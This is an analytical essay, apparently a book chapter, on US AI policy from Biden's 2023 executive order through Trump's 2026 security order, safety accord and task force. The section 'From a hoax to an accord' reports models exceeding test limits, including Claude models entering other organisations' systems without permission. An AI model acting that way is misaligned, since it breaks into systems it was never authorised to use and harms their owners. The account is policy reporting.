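In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what AI could do, as Levy recounts in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024). Biden had just given a medal to Bruce Springsteen, who comes from New Jersey. According to Quartz, a business news site, this led Biden to ask ChatGPT about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his own state, Delaware. He and Prabhakar had the chatbot explain the case as if to a six-year-old and then write a Supreme Court brief. Prabhakar also showed him an AI-made picture of his dog.

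*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) gives the fullest account of the months that followed. Biden's council of science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. In June he met researchers and civil society groups in San Francisco, where he told one speaker to take as long as needed. Four days before he signed the order, he went through it with his aides in the Oval Office. The meeting was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

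Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden saying that they could not "move at a normal government pace". Bruce Reed, Zients's deputy, said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". At Camp David, Reed and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it had given Biden more to worry about.

Almost all of these stories come from people who worked for Biden, and many told them while promoting the order, so they had an obvious reason to describe a curious and energetic president. The number of meetings is harder to exaggerate than his mood, and it suggests real interest. But only one story connects his reactions to a particular policy. Aides said the fake images and cloned voices he had seen and heard led him to prioritise labelling AI-made content, partly because he worried about fraudsters imitating older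 people's relatives. No similar account credits him with the order's most important provision, the duty to report on very large models.

Reed was responsible for much of the detailed work. Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed* reports that he oversaw national AI policy, and after the signing he convened the council of senior officials that tracked the agencies' progress. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* reports that former president Barack Obama discussed AI with Biden by telephone and over lunch in June 2023, then joined conversations with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Aides later said that Obama had helped draft the policy, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023).

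Some critics thought outsiders had too much influence. In *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, the Washington Examiner questioned the outside ties of White House staff who worked on AI. Ben Buchanan, an adviser on leave from Georgetown University, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff.

Biden also had political reasons to act. He believed that the government had responded too late to social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Trade unions and civil rights groups, important allies of his party, were asking for protection from harms AI was already causing. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office earlier in his presidency, said in an interview broadcast by the Michigan public radio station WKAR (2024) that the administration came under pressure after ChatGPT appeared and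 moved much faster than the government had on earlier questions about big technology companies. Any Democratic president would probably have issued some kind of AI order in those circumstances, so Biden's personal attention more likely explains how soon the order came and how much it covered.

### The July commitments

Biden gathered representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on 21 July 2023. He and Vice-President Kamala Harris had called in the heads of four of these companies in May. The full text of the announcement, in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contains eight promises:

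1. Test systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as help with biological or cyber attacks.
2. Share information about risks with other companies, governments, researchers and civil society.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from dishonest staff.
4. Make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that content is AI-made.
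6. Publish each system's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses.
7. Carry out research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple joined in July 2024. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to products the companies were already selling. For the September group, officials changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies meant to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. They did not agree to any deadlines, and nobody was responsible for checking that they kept the promises.

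### How the order worked

Biden's order covered civil rights, jobs, immigration, health and other subjects, but its only requirement for AI developers concerned the largest models. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

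It is difficult to know whether a model is dangerous before it is trained, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for danger. Until the Department of Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about a fifth of that, 2 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-4, the best-known model of the day. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because even a fairly small model of that kind could be dangerous.

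Owners also had to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in about 12 days. Officials would therefore know which organisations could train a reportable model before any training began.

A company with a reportable model had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model had performed in *red-teaming*, where testers try to make a system misbehave. The order did not let officials stop the training or delay a release, so if a company reported alarming results, the government would need another legal power to act.

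The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its authority to demand the reports. The act, a law from the Korean War, lets presidents direct parts of private industry for national defence. Biden had no new statute to use, and this one already allowed the government to collect information from companies. Republicans and some industry groups objected that he was stretching an emergency law to cover peacetime regulation. No court had decided the question when Trump revoked the order.

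Most of the other instructions went to agencies, with deadlines of 90 days to a year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Department of Commerce, had 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Treasury had 150 days to report on AI and the security of banks.

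Much of this technical work went to the US AI Safety Institute. Harris had announced the institute during the Bletchley summit, and the government placed it inside NIST. It had about a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, and like its British counterpart it had no regulatory powers.

### What agencies finished

Three months after the order, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had met every 90-day deadline and that developers now had to report their safety tests. After a year, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks on time. By then, the government had hired over 250 AI specialists, and companies had told the Department of Commerce about their test results, training plans and computing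 clusters.

Much of what the order produced was advice. In Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, described the year's work as "guidelines, memos, and reports". This was partly unavoidable, because agencies needed to study the technology before they could write sensible rules. But companies can ignore guidelines, and a new president can easily withdraw them.

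Agencies did finish some binding rules. The health department required makers of certified medical software to disclose how their predictive algorithms work. In a separate rule, it required health providers to look for discrimination in the AI tools they use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau approved a rule on algorithms that value homes. The White House listed all three rules among the order's achievements, but agencies had proposed them before Biden signed it, so his administration would probably have finished them without the order.

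When Biden left office, the rules most closely tied to frontier AI were still proposals, and the AI Safety Institute's guidelines on preventing misuse were still a draft. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce had proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their computers to train very powerful models. In September 2024 it had proposed permanent quarterly reporting by developers. Until the quarterly rule was final, developers' duty to report depended on the order itself. A final rule would have been slower to undo, because an agency normally has to publish its reasons and invite comments before repealing one. Biden's officials waited almost 11 months after the order to propose that rule, leaving only four months to finish it.

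### Why Congress did not make it law

When Biden announced the companies' commitments in July 2023, his administration also promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. Three months later, Congress was still in the early stages of debating safeguards, according to Boak and O'Brien, and it never got much further.

Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from January 2023, and Senate Democrats lacked the 60 votes needed to overcome opposition to most bills. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held private forums with technology executives, researchers and campaigners in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that asked committees to write bills. Some members of Congress wanted rules for frontier models, while others were more concerned about jobs, copyright, elections or competition with China.

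Of the policy's parts, the AI Safety Institute had the best chance of being written into law. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills to establish it in statute, and dozens of companies and research groups urged Congress to pass one, but neither became law. The presidential election had made Biden's order a partisan issue, and in July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal it. Just after Trump's victory, Mintz's *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, still described it as uncertain whether the outgoing Congress would take up any AI legislation. Republicans had little reason to preserve parts of a policy that their incoming president had promised to cancel.

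Biden put less effort into legislation than into the order. In his March 2024 State of the Union address, he gave AI a couple of sentences, one asking for a ban on voice impersonation. More pressure from him might have helped the small bill on the institute, which had Republican supporters, but it probably would not have got a compulsory reporting system through a Republican House in an election year.

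### What Trump ended and what he kept

Trump revoked the order as one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda on a single list. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a compilation of federal law, cites the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. Three days later, Trump signed another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), telling his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Officials were to suspend or change whatever conflicted with a new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. The revocation was immediate, but what happened to each rule, office and agreement depended on later decisions.

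| Part of Biden's policy | Position when Biden left office | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models | Companies were reporting | The order that required them was gone |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed | Lost the order it was meant to carry out |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Proposed | Lost its AI instructions, though a related order that Trump signed in January 2021 remained |
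| Safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI | In force | Trump's budget office replaced them in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and checks on high-impact uses |
| Health and home-valuation rules | Final | The revocation did not repeal them |
| US AI Safety Institute | Testing models | Became CAISI in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | In force | Both companies went on working with CAISI |
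| Companies' 2023 commitments | 16 signatories | Nobody withdrew them formally |

The main loss was the reporting duty, the only part of the order that entitled officials to information about frontier models even if the developer did not want to share it. The duty was also new and unpopular with Republicans, and it depended on a single procedural order, a kind that presidents have revoked more often than others.

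The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

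The tasks in his statement were less of a break than that language suggests. CAISI would stay inside NIST and continue the institute's work of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, with safety evaluations continuing.

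The institute had founded the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024 to test models for national security risks, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. According to a May 2026 update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce also continued under CAISI and grew to include more than ten agencies.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed the institute's survival to support from both parties, industry and the public. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied to keep the institute, so he was partly describing his own side's success. But the explanation is plausible. As in Britain, companies had little to fear from the institute, and they preferred one technical office in Washington to many agencies asking the same questions. The government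 also wanted to know what Chinese models could do, and it needed people who could test them. A 2020 law had already given NIST responsibilities for AI standards, so the work did not depend on Biden's order.

Trump's officials kept the voluntary testing and dropped the compulsory reporting. If a developer stopped cooperating with CAISI, the office could not fall back on the information that Biden's order had required the largest developers to provide. The British institute has the same weakness, but no British government had introduced a reporting requirement that was later dropped.

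### Did the companies keep their promises?

Trump could not revoke the July 2023 commitments, because the companies had made them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to assess whether the companies kept them.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had tested its models with outside experts or had a programme to detect dishonest staff. Each of the 16 companies got a point for a question only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

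The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53 per cent and Nvidia 50. Inflection, one of the seven original signatories, scored 37, and Apple came last with 13. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

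The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. This gap does not show that membership improved behaviour, because the forum's members are the largest developers and had the most staff and public attention. Some of the commitments also made little sense for the smaller signatories, a few of which hardly develop models at all.

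Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the top three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored 67 per cent. Some companies may have had good security but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the second-lowest average, 34 per cent for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to publicise those rewards.

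Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, both through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, so the promise had the most effect where a public body existed to receive the information. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-made content, is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produced sound or pictures, and the researchers counted them as having complied. Among the eight that did, the average was 84 per cent, still the highest for any commitment.

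These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be more or less than what they did. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. The researchers also scored generously in places, giving Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

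The scores also cannot show whether the White House changed anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing their models before July 2023, and every company got the point for describing what its models can do, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. The earliest signatories scored 69 per cent on average and the September group 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies making future commitments report six months after signing on what they have done about each promise and what they would not have done otherwise. Biden's staff could have asked for such reports in 2023, when the companies wanted to be seen at the White House.

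## Donald Trump's changes of course in 2025 and 2026

Trump began his second term in January 2025 by revoking Biden's order and promising AI companies that the government would keep out of their way. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting those companies to show security agencies their most powerful models before releasing them. Twelve days earlier he had cancelled a nearly identical order about three hours before he was due to sign it. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Within three weeks he had signed a safety accord with the leaders of six American AI companies and announced a federal task force on AI.

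The draft that Trump rejected in May leaked, so anyone can compare it with the order he did sign.

### Trump against the states

Trump could cancel Biden's order on his own, but he could not cancel state AI laws, which companies complained would make them follow dozens of different sets of rules. The federal government can override a valid state law only through an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one.

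In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, supported the clause. Many state officials from both parties objected, and senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Senate's Republican majority passed the rest of the bill the same day, so it was willing to follow the president on taxes and spending but not on blocking state AI laws.

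In November Trump again urged Congress to set a single national standard for AI, possibly through the annual defence bill, but the negotiators left it out. On 11 December he signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money.

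The December order could start lawsuits and put financial pressure on states, but it repealed no state laws. California's law on frontier developers took effect three weeks later. In March 2026 Trump went back to Congress with a framework for federal legislation covering children, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Two months later, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, OpenAI and Anthropic were still lobbying for the state laws they preferred, so they evidently expected states to keep legislating.

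### Mythos divides the president's advisers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. The company feared that hackers could use it against critical infrastructure, so it gave access only to selected partners, including large technology companies and banks. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms.

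The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Officials began to control access to Mythos without any formal rules. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more organisations, but it scrutinised OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, less closely. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described this as a kind of ad hoc licensing. The administration objected to licensing in principle, yet it was deciding case by case who could use one company's product.

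His advisers disagreed about what to do next. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency, while Sacks and his allies in venture capital thought advanced models were an asset that the government might damage. Sacks had left his White House job in late March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American developers alone.

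Wiles was less enthusiastic about regulation than this division suggests. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had proposed that the government review AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Government departments were also competing for control. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI, its testing office, to keep leading the evaluation of models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job themselves. CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking expertise that parts of the national security establishment had. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but deleted the details from its website within days.

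By 8 May, the planned order already left out compulsory approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). On 19 May, the White House began giving companies the details. E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* described a voluntary review by several agencies up to 90 days before a model's release. The next day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft put off deciding what to do if reviewers found a model dangerous.

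The review would still have differed from earlier tests, in which the companies did a lot of "hand holding" and explained what they expected their models to do, according to a former official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The official said agencies now felt ready to examine a model themselves.

### The cancelled ceremony

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order in the Oval Office the following afternoon. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to Görgen, the White House cancelled only an hour before the start.

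Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Görgen. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta were developing advanced models that the review might have covered. Kahn adds that people reportedly tried to get members of Vice-President JD Vance's staff to raise objections with Trump.

Sacks's part is the best documented. He had attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it, and argued that companies were already cooperating with the government and that reviews would slow them down and help China. He also feared that a later administration could make the voluntary process mandatory.

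Trump gave reporters a similar explanation. He said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico reported a less flattering reason: the companies' chief executives could not come at such short notice and were sending junior colleagues. That may have contributed, but Trump signed the later version without a ceremony, so the guest list can't have been his only concern.

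Anthropic and OpenAI had told the White House that they favoured voluntary vetting, so not all the companies wanted Trump to cancel. He was also going against part of his own movement. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just urged him to require tests of powerful models.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the episode showed that American AI policy depended on whoever had last spoken to the president. They accepted that the draft had drawbacks. A company that gave the government 90 days would release its model later than a rival that did not, and officials could favour some firms when choosing who got early access. It was also doubtful whether CAISI had enough staff, given that developers had recently released six models in three months. But they thought that if the order were cancelled, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that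 officials made up each time. If an AI-enabled attack followed, a White House under pressure might improvise something much harsher.

A week after their essay appeared, Trump signed the order after all.

### The draft and the signed order

White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed the text again on Monday 1 June, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Trump signed it privately the next day. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the final text, and Gizmodo published the full leaked draft.

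| Clause | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (section 1) | Praises light regulation and notes that advanced AI raises new security concerns | Same |
| Government networks (2a–c) | Agencies have 30 days to prioritise cyber defence and help local services get better tools | Same |
| Clearinghouse (2d) | The Treasury has 30 days to form a body that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | Same |
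| Grants and hiring (2e–f) | Officials have 30 days to look for grant money and 60 to expand the hiring of security specialists | Same |
| Who designs the review (3, opening) | The Treasury and security agencies, in consultation with the director of NIST and others | Adds the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
| Which models count (3a) | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on classified tests of hacking ability | Same |
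| Government access (3b) | Up to 90 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Trusted partners (3b) | The developer and the government select them together | Same |
| Licensing (3c) | Nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits | Same, word for word |
| Crime (4) | The attorney general prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Same |
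| General provisions (5) | Agencies follow existing law and budgets, and nobody can sue to enforce the order | Same |

The other changes are stylistic, such as replacing "U.S." with "United States." BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, also found only two notable differences. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) both call the texts nearly identical.

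Some accounts gave Sacks more credit than the comparison supports. A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause ruling out compulsory licensing. They may well have, but the clause was already in the May draft, so it cannot be a result of the telephone calls. Axios also reported that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework limited to advanced models. The framework in the draft was already voluntary and limited in that way, so if Sacks secured those features, he did so in the earlier negotiations.

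Only the shorter review plausibly resulted from the calls. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, so 30 days was a compromise. Adding the commerce secretary looks more like a result of competition between departments, since it gave the head of CAISI's department a formal role in designing the review.

The difference between 90 and 30 days matters less than it appears to, because both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme and a developer could always offer a week or nothing. A shorter period would delay companies less, which could persuade more of them to take part, but it would also give testers less time to find problems. The period runs until the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, not until its public release, as news reports often said. Those partners could have the model for some time before the public does.

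Both versions were much weaker than Biden's order on disclosure but more ambitious on access to models. Biden had required developers of the largest models to report their tests, whereas Trump's order did not require them to report anything. Its definition of a covered model is also based only on hacking ability and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. But Trump's framework offers officials access to the models themselves, while Biden's order gave them only information about the models. Neither president gave officials the power to stop a release.

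Anthropic and OpenAI called the signed order an important step, but Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use a supposedly voluntary process to gain influence over how companies build and use AI. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the NSA's director had so much discretion that the government could use the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

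Görgen had raised a related objection to the draft. Congress created the Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions people can challenge in court, while the NSA's tests are secret. Even if an intelligence agency learned what a new model could do long before the public did, that would not make the model safe.

The secrecy also makes progress on the order difficult to check. Agencies had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse and issue directives for civilian networks, and until 1 August to establish the tests and design the voluntary framework. The order does not require them to announce that they have met these deadlines or to name the developers taking part. The framework could exist without any company using it. Biden's White House, by contrast, chose to publish lists of completed tasks.

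### Whose decision was it?

According to Kahn's headline, technology billionaires convinced Trump to back off, and the timing supports this. The White House had already invited the executives when the calls began, and Trump repeated Sacks's argument about China afterwards. Without the calls, Trump would very probably have signed the 90-day version on 21 May.

But the callers could only persuade Trump. Bessent and Wiles held high office and officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, so another president might have told Sacks he was too late. Trump also seems to have needed little persuading. Axios reported that he was "not keen" on the first order, and a source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said he "just hates regulation". Most likely, he had agreed to something he did not much like, and Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg gave him a reason to change his mind.

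Twelve days later Trump accepted almost the same document, so neither he nor his callers had much lasting effect on its text. Sean Cooksey of BGR, Vance's former counsel, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico as calling the shorter review the AI industry's "latest victory". The verdicts differ because they rest on different comparisons: Sacks did well compared with the May draft, but the government still established a process that he had warned could become compulsory.

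Comparing the two texts probably understates Trump's influence, because officials wrote both for him. They had floated a required review but dropped it by early May, and Wiles rejected Hassett's idea by describing what kind of president Trump was. Advisers who know that the president dislikes regulation have little reason to propose a compulsory scheme to him. A Democratic president would probably have kept Biden's reporting duty, and might have strengthened it after Mythos. Having Trump as president therefore probably had much more effect on whether the rules were compulsory than on the number of days, even though he did nothing as visible about compulsion as cancelling a ceremony.

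Trump does not deserve much of the credit for the government's new interest in testing either. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, called the order a notable departure for an administration that had put innovation first. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it was "an immense shift" in tone. Trump had been president throughout, but Anthropic had since built Mythos, and Bessent and others had taken the danger seriously. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

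### From a hoax to an accord

During the summer, three of the largest developers disclosed that their models had gone beyond the limits of a test. Anthropic alone reported four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. Trump still called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In his speech to the United Nations the following week, he rejected any global scheme to control AI.

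On 29 September he had lunch at the White House with the leaders of several AI companies, then took reporters' questions for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. He announced that they had all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he compared to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

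*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls that the roughly one-page accord asks developers to establish. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that a model helps with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or hacks into systems itself. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls, and a board committee should receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

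The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 were also voluntary, and five of the six companies had signed those too. The new accord is more precise about who inside a company should answer for safety, and it adds an outside audit, which would be useful if companies give the auditors enough access. It creates no new regulatory requirements, but it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

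The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name a new official to lead AI policy at the White House.

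The accord came only fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, though the two are more consistent than they seem. Trump had dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, but he had not denied that AI agents could break into computers, which the companies themselves had admitted by then. The accord let him respond to those incidents without imposing a rule on anyone.

His language softened further in the autumn, but he still judged each proposal by whether it might threaten America's lead. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He had used the same standard when he cancelled the order in May. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according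 to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced on his social media platform a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other senior members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, and Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

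*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force also includes Vance, Bessent, Sacks and the defence secretary. Trump has therefore put leading figures from both sides of the May dispute on the same body. They could deliberate in the way Frazier and Rozenshtein found missing in May, or they could continue the same argument and leave Trump to settle it after another telephone call.

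The force's main task is to write a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is due around 1 February 2027. Christoph (2026), in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, covered the force's first meeting in mid-October, which was a small achievement.

Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that his announcement contained no specific actions or oversight. A president cannot create new regulatory powers by naming a task force. Some members already have powers in their own jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and Bessent's department had a leading part in carrying out the June order. Joining the force did not give any of them the authority to inspect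 a frontier model or delay its release.

The most visible change so far is in vocabulary. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to put the term into law. By late November, the Pentagon had renamed its AI office and redesigned the office's website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as it had done under the old name.

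If the force recommends compulsory testing in February, Trump might not have to wait for Congress, because he could try to use the Defense Production Act, as Biden did. But he would have to persuade or overrule Sacks.

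## Binding laws in the European Union and South Korea

Biden and Trump could each change American AI policy by executive order, partly because Congress had passed no AI statute that prevented this. The European Union and South Korea have binding AI laws. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, a few months after France's president publicly criticized it. South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024, twelve days after parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, which suspended him from office. Neither law fits the idea that binding rules need a national leader to campaign for them.

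### Von der Leyen's promise

Ursula von der Leyen has been president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, since December 2019. She isn't a head of state or government, but only the Commission can propose most EU laws, so its president has great influence over what the EU legislates on. When she asked the European Parliament to approve her appointment in July 2019, she promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. The Commission published a discussion paper in that time, but didn't propose a law until April 2021.

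Much of the groundwork predated von der Leyen's presidency. The previous Commission appointed an expert group on AI in 2018, which published ethical guidelines the following year. Parliament called for binding rules in October 2020. Another Commission president would probably have proposed something too, but von der Leyen's promise made AI an early priority and committed her officials to a law rather than more guidelines.

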